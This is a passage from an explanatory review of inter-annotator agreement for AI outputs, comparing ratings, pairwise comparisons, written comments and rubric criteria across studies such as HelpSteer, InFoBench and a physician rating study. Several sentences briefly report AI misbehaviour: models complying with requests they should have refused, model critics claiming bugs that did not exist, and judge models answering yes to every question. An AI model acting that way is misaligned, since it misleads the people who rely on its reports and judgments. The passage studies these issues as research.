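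The students' preferences under the two methods matched in 60% of cases, with a kappa of 0.50. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that ratings and comparisons may measure different things. However, they did not have any students repeat the same task, and participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed their preferences in 32% of cases even when the method stayed the same. Some of the 40% of cases that did not match must therefore reflect ordinary inconsistency over time.

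### Why conflicts gather on close pairs

In Bansal and colleagues' data, conflicts were most common when the two answers had similar ratings. Thurstone's formula predicts this even if people value the same things under both methods. Suppose two people judge a pair independently, with equal spreads, uncorrelated fluctuations and no ties allowed.

| True difference in quality, in units of σ | Judgments that favour the better answer | Chance that two judgments conflict |
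|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 46% |
| 1 | 76% | 36% |
| 2 | 92% | 14% |
| 3 | 98% | 3% |

Small fluctuations can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal answers, but not of two that are far apart. The same pattern appears when language models act as judges. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had models compare school essays that people had graded from 1 to 6, then swapped the order of the essays. Most changes in verdict occurred when the two grades were close.

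Rating scales also create ties on close pairs. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, about 80% of the answers received more than 4 out of 7, so many good answers had the same rating. Ratings tied in 40.8% of pairs, compared with 30.9% for comparisons. A worker who gives two answers a 6 may still slightly prefer one, and only a comparison can record that preference. The researchers count this as a conflict, although the worker has not contradicted themselves.

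A change in what people value also matters most on close pairs. Suppose one answer is more accurate and the other is easier to read by about as much. An annotator who gives slightly more weight to accuracy when comparing than when rating will reverse the order. If one answer were much better on both counts, the weights would make no difference. The concentration of conflicts on close pairs therefore cannot show whether they come from noise or from a change in what people value.

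Pooling many labels helps separate the two explanations, because noise averages out and a shared change in values doesn't. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), scores built from many human comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.85 with experts' direct scores on one dataset. Song and colleagues' three protocols also produced the same winner for nine of ten pairs of systems, although ordinary MQM and plain ranking agreed on only 57% of individual passages for Chinese and 54% for German. In both cases, the methods disagreed often about single items but much less about the overall order.

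Bansal and colleagues did find a conflict in pooled results. They trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from the same language model. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference answer, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. The 0.7-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance on 553 requests, so the ratings don't show that the order reversed. But a researcher who collected only ratings would have seen no advantage in training on comparisons, even though it roughly doubled the gain when people compared answers.

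## The view that written feedback tells more than scores

Ratings and comparisons don't record the annotator's reasons, but in a comment, an annotator can name the fault, explain why it matters and suggest a fix. In the Suez Canal example, "The canal opened in 1869, not 1896" gives the error and its correction in seven words.

Marked spans with categories also show where an error is and what kind it is, but only if the kind is on the researcher's list. If the person had wanted an answer short enough for a quiz card, an annotator could write that Answer A is too long, but a form with boxes only for false, irrelevant and missing information has no place for that complaint. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *HelpSteer3* that a low correctness score for an answer thousands of words long doesn't show where the mistakes are. They collected comments from more than 7,000 people on answers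 from language models. In *RLBFF* (2025), the same team used a language model to reduce each comment to named qualities, each with a yes or no. After strict filtering, 1,414 different names remained. Some are near-synonyms, but there are still too many for a rating form.

### Whether comments help to improve outputs

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of this view. For each of several thousand Reddit posts, an annotator compared two machine-written summaries, wrote a comment on the most important shortcoming of a third, and wrote an ideal summary. A language model then rewrote the third summary using the comment.

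When the model had seen the comment, its rewritten summary fixed the shortcoming in 49.6% of cases, compared with 30.8% when it hadn't, so the comments clearly helped direct the repair. The effect on overall quality was smaller. People preferred the rewritten summary to the original 63.9% of the time when the model had seen the comment and 59.4% when it hadn't, a gap that could be due to chance.

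Scheurer and colleagues also trained a model on rewritten summaries, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. A reward model trained on the comparisons did better when it picked the best of 64 summaries from an existing model, but the two methods aren't directly comparable because the first produced only one summary. Combining the methods raised the preference rate to 50.8%, which suggests that comments and comparisons contain partly different information.

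None of these results shows whether two people would have written the same comment.

### Why agreement on free text is hard to define

Kappa requires a fixed list of items, which comments, like freely marked spans, don't provide. Comments also have no fixed set of labels, so two annotators may use different words for the same fault, or the same word for different faults. "Inaccurate" could refer to the date of the canal's opening or to the claim about ships. A researcher has to decide what counts as one point and when two points are the same.

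Limited space may also lead annotators to leave out faults they noticed. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared two answers and justified their choice in one or two sentences. About 49% of the justifications contained a word associated with correctness. In an earlier collection without that limit, where justifications were more than twice as long, the share was 68%. The two collections also differed in their requests and answers, but some annotators with less space probably noticed an error and left it out.

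Computed similarity between two comments is a poor substitute for agreement. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,227 photographs from a Reddit forum, each with three critiques by different people. On a measure of topical similarity where identical texts score 1, each human critique scored 0.51 on average against the more similar of the other two. Critiques by nine AI models scored between 0.59 and 0.65 against the most similar human critique. By this measure, the models agreed with people more than people agreed with one another.

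But when two human annotators and four AI judges rated whether a model and a person had made the same points, the average ratings were close to "mostly different". The similarity scores also barely changed when the models couldn't see the photograph. The lower score for people doesn't prove that they disagreed, because critics on a public forum can read earlier comments and have little reason to repeat them.

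### Three methods applied to two comments

Suppose P and Q write these comments on Answer A:

- P: "The canal opened in 1869, not 1896. Leave out the line about Panama."
- Q: "The year is wrong. The first sentence is unnecessary, because nobody asked where the canal is."

A researcher can code the comments into categories and calculate kappa. With the categories of factual error, irrelevance and missing information, a coder would assign the first two to both comments and the third to neither. P and Q therefore agree on all three categories. (A real kappa would need many more answers than one.)

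The researcher can also split the comments into single claims and match them. P and Q both claim that the year is wrong, but P also calls the Panama sentence irrelevant, while Q calls the first sentence irrelevant. Only one of each annotator's two claims matches, so F1, calculated as for marked spans, is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2), or 0.50. P also gave the correct year, and if the researcher counts that as a third claim, F1 falls to 2 × 1 / (3 + 2), or 0.40.

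Researchers already use this method to compare models with people. *EnGRICH* (2026) scores a model's critique by matching its claims one to one with a checklist that another model compiled from human comments. But such checklists can hide disagreement among annotators. For *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), three annotators evaluated each pair of creative texts, and a language model then merged similar points, removed vague ones and resolved conflicts. A critique that matches the resulting list may contradict one of the three annotators.

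The third method is to ask each writer whether they endorse the other's comment. Q looks up the date, accepts it, and also accepts the point about Panama, which Q had overlooked. P accepts that the year is wrong but rejects Q's other point, because a reader needs to know where the canal is to understand why ships used it. Between them, they accept three of the four original claims.

| Method | Result for P and Q |
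|---|---|
| Code into categories | Same answer on 3 of 3 categories |
| Match single claims | F1 of 0.50, or 0.40 if the correct year is a separate claim |
| Ask for endorsement | 3 of 4 claims accepted |

The categories don't show that P and Q objected to different sentences. Claim matching detects this, but it treats both unmatched claims alike, even though Q had overlooked the fault P raised and P disagreed with the one Q raised. Only endorsement separates an omission from a difference of opinion. However, people may accept a plausible claim without checking it. A researcher could test for this by mixing in false comments and counting how many people accept them.

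### What the early study left unmeasured

Scheurer and colleagues measured annotator agreement only on the comparisons. Seventeen annotators judged the same ten posts. They matched the researchers' choices 81.0% of the time and one another's 70% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.40 if both summaries in a pair were equally likely to win. Ten posts are too few for a precise estimate.

The researchers reviewed samples of written feedback by hand when they recruited annotators. The annotators also reported that 92.0% of their own comments covered every important shortcoming. Neither check shows whether a second person would have named the same shortcoming. In the main collection, one worker did all three tasks for each post, so no post has a second comment to compare.

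The ideal summaries provide some indirect evidence. They avoided the shortcoming named in the comment 74.0% of the time, even though the procedure didn't require writers to follow the comment. But the same worker wrote both the comment and the summary, so this figure reflects each worker's consistency rather than agreement between workers.

Coding these comments into categories would not have helped much. About 77% concerned coverage (whether the summary included the important information), 16% accuracy, 5% coherence and 2% something else. Two people who chose categories at random in those proportions would pick the same one 62% of the time. Two comments about coverage might also ask for different facts.

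The same percentages are some evidence against the claim that comments reveal unforeseen faults, since only one comment in fifty fell outside three broad categories. However, the instructions named those categories and called for just one shortcoming, which may have influenced what people wrote.

### Feedback inside conversations

People also give written feedback without being asked, when they tell a chatbot that its last answer was wrong or request something it left out. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, coded user messages in 109 conversations for such feedback. They used one category for praise, one for messages without feedback, and four for negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error without correcting it, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information.

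Two of the researchers independently coded about 54 conversations. Cohen's kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for whether it was positive, negative or absent, and 0.60 for the exact type. Agreement was good for free text but fell when the coders had to choose among more types, as it did for the propaganda techniques.

These figures measure agreement between coders, not between the people who wrote the feedback. Each conversation had one user, so nobody knows whether another user would have complained about the same answer. Two coders can agree that a message is a complaint even if the complaint is unjustified. The categories also describe how the user reacted more than what was wrong. For example, a user might rephrase a request after either a false date or a poor translation.

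Even praise can be misleading. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that some users praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused. When they used the content of complaints to train a model, it improved on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

### Quality checks in larger collections

For the HelpSteer3 comments, Wang and colleagues assigned three to five people to each answer. Every comment had to begin by stating how helpful the answer was, from "not" to "perfectly" helpful. The researchers kept the three comments with the closest helpfulness ratings, and dropped answers on which even those three differed widely. They did not measure agreement on the content of the comments. One reason they give for collecting several comments is that people may identify different problems even when their overall ratings are similar.

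The related preference data have much higher agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.890. This applies only to the preference scores, after Wang and colleagues had again kept the three closest annotations and removed pairs with large disagreements. Such selection can produce agreement even when annotators choose at random. If five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three always make the same choice, so keeping only those three would give perfect agreement. The effect was weaker here because the scale had six levels and some pairs had only three annotators, but the published kappa is still higher than it would have been for all the annotators. The researchers only counted keywords in the written justifications.

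*RLBFF* comes closest to measuring agreement on content. A language model extracted about 1.2 million named qualities from the HelpSteer3 comments. Wang and colleagues kept a quality only if every other person who commented on the same answer had mentioned a similar one, which left about 100,000, or 8%. Their figures imply that, for roughly a third of the answers, all the commenters mentioned at least one similar quality. This underestimates agreement because the researchers made the filter strict enough to discard some genuine matches. But it also overestimates agreement in one respect, because three people who all mention accuracy may have different errors in mind.

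Three volunteers then checked 126 of the extracted qualities against the original comments. The majority supported the extraction in 88.9% of cases, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.447. Kappa was probably low partly because most extractions were correct, just as rare errors lowered it in the clean batch. Still, the volunteers sometimes disagreed about what a comment meant, even though they weren't judging whether it was right.

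HelpSteer3 also had a separate group edit the answers according to the comments, which resembles a test of whether the editors endorsed the comments. At first, many editors made the changes they thought necessary instead of the ones in the comments, and the researchers had such edits redone. Some may have disagreed with the comments, while others may have wanted less work, since their edits tended to shorten the answers.

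### Whether people agree on which comment is good

Reviewers can also judge the comments themselves. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), three doctoral students compared critiques of 200 answers and also compared the revised answers that resulted. Pairs of students agreed much less often on which critique was better (58.5% to 63%) than on which revised answer was better (73.5% to 79.5%). If ties were not an option, the average agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.22 for critiques and 0.53 for revised answers.

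In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem at OpenAI, where contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of a computer program was better. One critique might describe a serious bug but also include a false claim, while the other made only two trivial points. Agreement improved considerably when the contractors had a description of a bug that someone had deliberately inserted. They also agreed more on whether a critique mentioned that bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. So a narrow question with a known answer helps here too, but the faults in ordinary outputs aren't known in advance.

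Contractors typically rated their own critiques higher than independent reviewers did. This is a reason to doubt the 92.0% that Scheurer and colleagues got by asking writers about their own comments. OpenAI also had more experienced reviewers check a sample of the comparison work, a median of 14% of each contractor's tasks.

Annotators still disagree when they judge one point at a time. For *PaperCritic* (2026), three experts rated 226 separate points from reviews of seven machine-learning papers on whether each point was sound, how closely it related to the paper's claims, and how serious it was. Their agreement score was 0.597. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), the researchers themselves rated critiques of philosophical and other conceptual positions and went back over their ratings, but they acknowledge that some subjectivity remains.

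Comments can nevertheless reveal faults that people accept once they see them. McAleese and colleagues had a model critique answers that one contractor had called "flawless". When the critique identified a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly low ratings. The comparison is imperfect because the first group contained only answers in which the model claimed to have found a problem. Some contractors may also have accepted false criticisms, since the model sometimes described bugs that didn't exist.

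## Which qualities can be judged part by part

An annotator can check the date in sentence 2 of Answer A without reading the rest of the answer. Relevance is harder to judge this way. Sentence 1 says where the canal is, which nobody asked, but it helps the reader understand sentence 3. An annotator who rates sentence 1 alone has to decide how much credit to give it for that help. Finer labels may therefore make annotators more consistent about qualities that depend on one place in the text, and less consistent about qualities that belong to the whole. Krishna and colleagues studied only faithfulness, which can be checked in one place, so their results can't show whether finer labels reduce consistency on qualities of the whole text.

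### Six physicians, whole answers and single sentences

Bologna and colleagues tested three qualities using 300 answers to 100 questions that patients had typed into a health app. Each question had one answer from doctors, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six physicians with 3 to 15 years of patient care rated the answers in two groups of three. Each group covered 50 questions, so three physicians rated each answer and each physician rated 150 answers.

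Every physician rated whole answers and also rated up to six randomly chosen sentences from each answer, one at a time, with the rest of the answer visible. They rated some answers first as a whole and others first by sentence, so practice and memory should not have favoured either method much.

The researchers merged the five-point ratings into three levels (agree, neutral, disagree). For the sentence ratings, they calculated agreement on single sentences and again after combining each physician's sentence ratings into one yes/no verdict per answer. They combined the ratings by the same rule that made Answer A incorrect but relevant, and one sentence about risks was enough for an answer to count as disclosing them. The values are Randolph's kappas.

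| Quality | Whole answers | Single sentences | Sentences combined into a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

The instructions help explain the pattern. One patient asked what causes ringworm, and the doctors' answer ends by saying that it is usually treated with antifungal drugs applied to the skin. Any physician can confirm that from the sentence alone. But the instructions define a relevant answer as one that addresses all the concerns in the question, gives the requested details and leaves out unrelated information. No single sentence can address every concern, so each physician had to decide how to apply that definition to a sentence. One might accept the line about treatment as useful to someone with ringworm, while another might reject it because the patient asked only about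 causes.

Risk disclosure is difficult to judge both in whole answers and in single sentences. The definition requires all potential consequences, so a physician who rates a whole answer has to think of the risks it leaves out, and two physicians may think of different ones. A physician who rates a sentence about what a drug is for has to choose between "disagree" and "neutral", although nobody would expect that sentence to mention a risk. One physician found the risk question easier to answer for sentences. Agreement was 0.43 for single sentences but only 0.27 for the combined verdicts, close to the 0.24 for whole answers. Bologna and colleagues draw no conclusion about which method is better for this quality.

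The rating method also changed which answers scored highest for correctness. The doctors' answers scored 0.78 out of 1 when physicians rated them whole and 0.99 when they rated individual sentences. GPT-4's score rose only from 0.92 to 0.98, and Llama's stayed at 0.93. The doctors wrote the shortest answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that physicians who read a whole answer mistook detail for correctness. The physicians may instead have marked short answers down for omissions, which a rating of one sentence can't record. Raters who judge one sentence at a time can also miss an error that arises between sentences, such as two statements about a dose that are each acceptable but contradict each other.

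### How far the coefficient shapes these results

Randolph's kappa does not adjust for one label being much more common than the rest. The physicians called nearly everything correct, with combined sentence ratings for correctness averaging about 0.97 across the three sources of answers. Two people who each called a random 97% of answers correct would agree on 0.97² + 0.03², or 94%, of them. For a yes/no verdict, 94% agreement gives a Randolph's kappa of 0.88, the same as the published figure.

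The same calculation can be done for the other verdicts on correctness and relevance. The table treats the average ratings as shares of favourable labels. For whole answers, it also splits the remaining labels evenly between "neutral" and "disagree".

| Verdict | Favourable labels | Raw agreement | Agreement expected from label shares | Randolph's kappa | Kappa based on label shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
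| Correctness, whole answers | 88% | 83% | 78% | 0.74 | About 0.2 |
| Correctness, sentences combined | 97% | 94% | 94% | 0.88 | About 0 |
| Relevance, whole answers | 85% | 81% | 73% | 0.71 | About 0.3 |
| Relevance, sentences combined | 72% | 65% | 60% | 0.29 | About 0.1 |

These estimates are rough, and rounding in the published figures alone could raise the second kappa to about 0.2 or push it below zero. Still, sentence ratings no longer have an advantage for correctness, and the large gap in relevance becomes modest. Much of the original contrast seems to come from differences in how often physicians gave favourable labels under each method.

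Some researchers would object to this correction. *MARCH* (2025), a test of how language models handle ambiguous questions, reports a low Fleiss' kappa for a quality that nearly all annotators marked "yes", and attributes the low value to the lopsided labels rather than to real disagreement. But as with the clean batch, labels that are nearly all the same can't show whether the physicians would have found the same errors.

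The choice of measure can matter even more in grading. For *Exposía* (2026), two instructors graded students' draft research proposals on 36 criteria. Their weighted agreement, which gives partial credit for near matches, averaged 0.787, but Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.198. For form and structure, the values were 0.97 and 0.33. On several criteria, more than 90% of the grades were the same.

The rules for combining sentence labels also affect the results. If one incorrect sentence makes an answer fail, a physician who wrongly marks 2% of sentences as incorrect will fail about 11% of six-sentence answers. Raw agreement was about 93% for sentences and 94% for answers, although this rule would be expected to produce more disagreement about answers. Many of the sentence disagreements may have been between "neutral" and "agree", neither of which makes an answer incorrect, or they may have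 clustered in a few answers.

The relevance figure is more surprising. An answer fails only if a physician finds none of the sentences shown relevant. That should be rare, so physicians should usually agree, but the implied raw agreement is only 65%. Some physicians may have interpreted relevance so narrowly that they rejected every sentence, or the researchers may have applied a stricter rule than the one they describe.

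Bologna and colleagues also had each physician rate six answers a second time at the end of the study. For relevance, physicians matched their own earlier ratings 86.1% of the time on whole answers and 63.9% on sentences. For correctness, they were also more consistent on whole answers (97.2% against 86.4%), although different physicians agreed with each other more on sentences. For risks, physicians matched their own ratings more often on sentences (66.7% against 47.2%). The whole-answer figures are based on only 36 repeated ratings, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

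Every measure therefore supports judging relevance as a whole, though the size of the advantage is uncertain. For factual qualities, the Fleiss' kappas of 0.53 to 0.74 that Krishna and colleagues found for clauses are better evidence than the Randolph's kappa of 0.90 from the physicians.

### Ratings of named qualities

In attribute rating, annotators score the whole text separately for each quality. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier collection by the team behind HelpSteer3, about 1,000 people rated chatbot answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes. At least three people rated each answer. Helpfulness is the broadest attribute and serves as an overall score. The first three columns of numbers are weighted Cohen's kappas at successive stages of the project.

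| Attribute | Early ratings | After clearer guidelines and checks | After the final filter | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1.27 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.76 |

Annotators agreed about as much on helpfulness as on correctness, and much more than on the other three attributes, even in the early ratings. Helpfulness is the broadest of the five, so narrower questions don't always produce more agreement.

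Kappa for coherence is low partly because nearly all the answers were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, so annotators had few real differences to agree about. The published standard deviations suggest that annotators were about as close on coherence as on helpfulness, with two annotators' scores typically differing by 0.7 to 0.9 points. The low kappa is therefore weak evidence that people can't judge coherence.

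Clearer instructions also helped. Early on, annotators didn't know whether an answer had to be coherent with previous turns of the conversation, or how to rate helpfulness when the request was unclear. The team settled how to handle such cases with the company that supplied the annotators. It also removed annotators who often disagreed with others and kept only the three closest ratings for each answer, so the second column of kappas reflects both better instructions and this selection. Over the whole project, the researchers and the company discarded about half of all ratings.

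The last filter removed answers on which annotators' helpfulness scores were more than two points apart. Kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, even though the filter did not use correctness scores. Kappa for complexity and verbosity hardly changed. Annotators who disagreed about whether an answer was helpful mostly also disagreed about whether it was correct.

### Single requirements against an overall score

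*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) allows a sharper comparison for instruction following, because the same people judged the same outputs with an overall score and with separate criteria. It divides each instruction into requirements that annotators mark yes or no. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each starting with the word "CUSTOMER" and a number. Annotators judge the number of reviews, their length, the balance of positive and negative, and the prefix separately. If even one review has two sentences, the answer for length is no.

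Three experts judged the outputs of five language models for 50 instructions. They first gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, then answered the yes/no questions. To make the two methods comparable, the researchers converted the results into preferences between pairs of models (first better, equal or second better) and calculated Fleiss' kappa.

| Instructions | Overall scores | Share of requirements met |
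|---|---|---|
| 25 easy ones | 0.241 | 0.537 |
| 25 hard ones | 0.302 | 0.493 |
| All 50 | 0.284 | 0.532 |

Experts agreed far more when they judged one requirement at a time. The coefficient is Fleiss' kappa, so many ties can't explain the gap the way lopsided labels explain the physicians' figures. Here the gain in agreement is larger for easy instructions than for hard ones, although the paper's introduction describes it as particularly large for hard ones.

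The order of the tasks could have helped the second method, since the experts had already read every output once. Qin and colleagues chose this order to keep the detailed questions from influencing the overall scores. The overall scores could still have influenced the yes/no answers, but that would have carried the experts' disagreement about overall scores into the second task and lowered its kappas. Averaging also explains some of the gain, because each share combines several labels (4.5 per instruction in the full collection), while an overall score is a single label.

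For most of these requirements, such as having ten reviews, an expert has to check the whole text rather than one part of it, as with a date. But each requirement has an explicit test. According to the paper, some easy instructions lack one, such as a request for a questionnaire that is "helpful" to hotel guests. Requirements about the whole output can therefore produce good agreement if the criterion clearly defines what counts. The physicians' definition of relevance did not do this, even for a single sentence.

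### Why a total can be more consistent than its parts

In some studies, people agree less on separate criteria than on the total score. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) used 631 short texts by German students on four economics tasks and four medical ones. Two to five trained raters marked each text against a list of mostly yes/no criteria. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha and leaves out a preliminary check of whether the student had made a serious attempt.

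| Task | Total score | Average of single criteria | Lowest and highest criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging people to save energy | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.04 to 0.65 |
| Pilots' strike | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.25 to 0.64 |
| Location for a start-up | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.58 |
| Wind park | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.23 to 0.63 |
| Breathing problems | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.08 to 0.97 |
| Declining vision | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.03 to 0.70 |
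| Circulation problems | 0.71 | 0.61 | −0.02 to 1.00 |
| Ear infection | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.03 to 1.00 |

Raters scored each criterion separately, and a formula averaged those scores into a total. In every task, raters agreed more on the total than on the individual criteria on average, and in economics no criterion had higher agreement than the total. Baumartz and colleagues conclude that raters agree more on a holistic assessment. But no rater gave an overall judgment, so the result doesn't show that people would agree if asked for one score.

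The total can be steadier because differences on single criteria partly cancel. Suppose P gives a student credit for a clear conclusion but not for coherent reasoning, and Q does the opposite. They disagree on two criteria and give the same total. Agreement also depends on how much the totals differ between students. If each of n criteria has reliability r, and c is the correlation between the real qualities behind them, the reliability of the total is

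r × (1 + (n − 1) × c) / [r × (1 + (n − 1) × c) + 1 − r]

For the nudging task, n is 6 and we can use the average alpha of 0.31 as an estimate of r. If the qualities are unrelated, c is 0 and the total is no more reliable than one criterion. This is what happened with the single facts in the summaries that Liu and colleagues studied. But a student who argues well probably also reaches a clear conclusion. The reliability of the total rises to 0.61 if c is 0.5 and to 0.73 if c is 1. The actual alpha of 0.65 is between these two values, so ordinary averaging can explain the result.

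Blank and off-topic texts also made agreement easier. When a rater decided that a student had not made a serious attempt, which happened about 6% of the time, every other criterion automatically received the lowest value.

A total score can be reliable even when one of its criteria is not. On the nudging task, alpha for whether the text reached a clear conclusion was only 0.04, mostly because one rater applied the criterion differently from the others. The total would still rank students fairly well, but a teacher could not rely on the label to tell a student whether their conclusion was clear.

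Agreement on the medical criteria fits the idea that people agree best on local evidence. For many of these criteria, raters check whether the student mentions a particular diagnosis, treatment or complication. Of the 64 single criteria, 23 had a higher alpha than the total for the same task. Alphas for coherence, which raters can judge only from the whole text, ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across the eight tasks.

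People can also agree well on a true overall score. In *ICLE++* (2026), a collection of graded essays, annotators judged overall quality with an alpha of 0.755. They gave the same score to 58.8% of essays and differed by more than half a point on only 5.2%. Annotators could interpret narrower criteria differently. When an essay topic had several components, some gave a high score to any essay that stuck to one of them, while others wanted the essay to cover them all.

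### The halo effect

Separate ratings are useful only if people judge the qualities separately. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the term "halo effect" to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920 and defines it as an overall impression influencing judgments of single attributes. An annotator who likes Answer A's fluent style may score it generously for correctness without checking the date. According to *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring by language models, researchers have documented the effect extensively among human essay raters.

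Halo can raise agreement. If P and Q both like an answer's style and let that decide all five of their scores, they will agree on five attributes after making one judgment each. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a review of how supervisors assess nurses, describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed even though their ratings showed halo and leniency.

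The halo effect lowers agreement when annotators' first impressions differ. If P likes the answer and Q doesn't, P may score it higher on every attribute. Their differences then no longer cancel in the total, and adding attributes doesn't help, just as adding clauses doesn't reduce differences in strictness.

The HelpSteer2 ratings may contain such an effect. Correctness and helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.943. According to Wang and colleagues, this is because nearly all the answers were coherent, so correctness decided which were helpful. That is plausible but can't be the full explanation, because random errors in two sets of scores limit how strongly they can correlate. If the final kappas of about 0.79 measure the reliability of one person's scores, the average of three people's scores has a reliability of about 0.92. Two attributes with unrelated errors could then have a correlation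 of at most 0.92, even if the underlying qualities were identical. A correlation of 0.943 therefore suggests that annotators who scored an answer too high on one attribute tended to do so on the other.

Halo would produce shared errors like these, but so would overlooking a mistake. Annotators who miss a false date will overrate both correctness and helpfulness, though both ratings are reasonable given what they noticed. To separate the two causes, a researcher could change one quality and see whether ratings of an unrelated one change. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* describes a similar test for language models, in which researchers add a favourable or unfavourable description of one attribute and ask the model to rate another. With human annotators, a researcher could put a wrong date into half the copies of an answer and ask people to rate only its fluency. If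 those copies got lower scores, correctness would be affecting the annotators' fluency ratings.

Asking about one criterion at a time may reduce the problem. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested this on two language models, using the instructions and expert labels from InFoBench. GPT-4o's answers had a Kendall correlation of 0.167 with the experts' answers when it answered all the yes/no questions about an output in one request, and 0.464 when it answered each question in a separate request. For Llama 3.1, the correlation rose from 0.166 to 0.445. Both models tended to answer yes to everything when they received the questions together. People may not have this tendency to the same degree, and separate questions would take them longer.

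### Who writes the criteria

Breaking a judgment into criteria also moves some of the work to the person who writes them. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much depends on that person. They collected 1,147 pairs of AI outputs with a known human preference and wrote a rubric for each request, usually with four to six yes/no criteria. Two experts wrote criteria independently, without seeing the outputs, and a senior reviewer kept the ones they agreed on and dropped any that were subjective or unimportant.

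In a test on 100 of these pairs, two people used rubrics to choose the better output. Their choices matched the known preference 92.0% of the time with human-written rubrics, but only 61.0% of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini model, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

One request in the collection, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", doesn't give an interest rate. Under the human-written rubric, the output should point out the missing information, ask the user for the rate and avoid a calculation based on guesses. The model-written rubric covers the arithmetic. An output that assumes a rate of 3% and calculates correctly therefore passes the model-written rubric but fails the human-written one. Two annotators could agree on every criterion in the model-written rubric and both choose the worse output.

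The gap between 92.0% and 61.0% is too large to be due to chance, but its size partly reflects how the researchers chose the pairs. They looked for pairs where the worse output was longer, better formatted or more confident, or where the request had unstated conditions. Poor criteria would probably do less damage on ordinary pairs. The test also didn't have people judge without a rubric, so it doesn't show whether the model-written criteria made them judge worse than they would have without one.

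The figures also measure accuracy against a reference, not agreement between the two annotators. High agreement on well-defined criteria is useful only if the criteria cover what matters. Here, the people who wrote the criteria had to notice that the request was unanswerable before anyone could judge that point yes or no.

### How to combine the criteria

A researcher who wants one verdict from several criteria needs a rule for combining them, and the rule affects agreement. Huynh and colleagues compared overall scores with combined criteria on essays and on the InFoBench outputs. For the essays they used Pareto dominance, which counts one essay as better than another only if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. Under this rule, a disagreement about one criterion can remove a verdict that an average would keep. Suppose one rater gives essay X a 4 on all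 four criteria and essay Y a 3 on all four, which makes X better. If another rater gives the same scores except for a 5 for Y on one criterion, Pareto dominance produces no winner, although X still has the higher average, 4 to 3.5.

InFoBench scored each output by the share of requirements it met. The same three experts gave overall scores and answered yes or no on each requirement. They agreed with one another more on the requirements than on the overall scores, but preferences based on the two kinds of label had a Kendall correlation of only about 0.53 to 0.55.

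The paper's main results measure agreement between people and models, so they are only indirect evidence about agreement among people. Agreement was not consistently higher on separate criteria than on overall scores. For one set of essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human raters was 0.437 on the overall score and higher on four of five criteria. For two other sets, it was lower on every criterion than on the overall score. Huynh and colleagues suggest that splitting helped with the first set because its overall rubric combined many decisions in each score, while the rubrics for the other two were simpler. On InFoBench, GPT-4o agreed with people more on overall scores (0.536) than on requirements (0.464), the opposite of what Qin and colleagues found among their experts. Huynh and colleagues suggest that scoring by the share of requirements met is part of the reason, because it gives trivial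 and essential requirements equal weight.

In the Suez Canal example, the winner can depend on the rule for combining labels. Suppose P and Q agree on three criteria: whether the date is right, whether the answer explains why the canal mattered to shipping, and whether everything in it is relevant. Answer A meets only the second, and Answer B meets the first and third. B wins by two to one on the share of criteria met, neither wins under Pareto dominance, and A wins by three points to two if the explanation counts three times as much as each of the other criteria. P and Q's labels are the same in every case, so the researcher who sets the weights makes the choice on which they originally disagreed.

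## Whether disagreement between annotators means error

Two annotators can prefer different answers about the Suez Canal without either making a mistake, but other disagreements come from mistakes. Agreement scores can't distinguish between these cases, so a researcher needs other evidence to decide whether and how to reduce a disagreement.

### Four causes of the same mismatch

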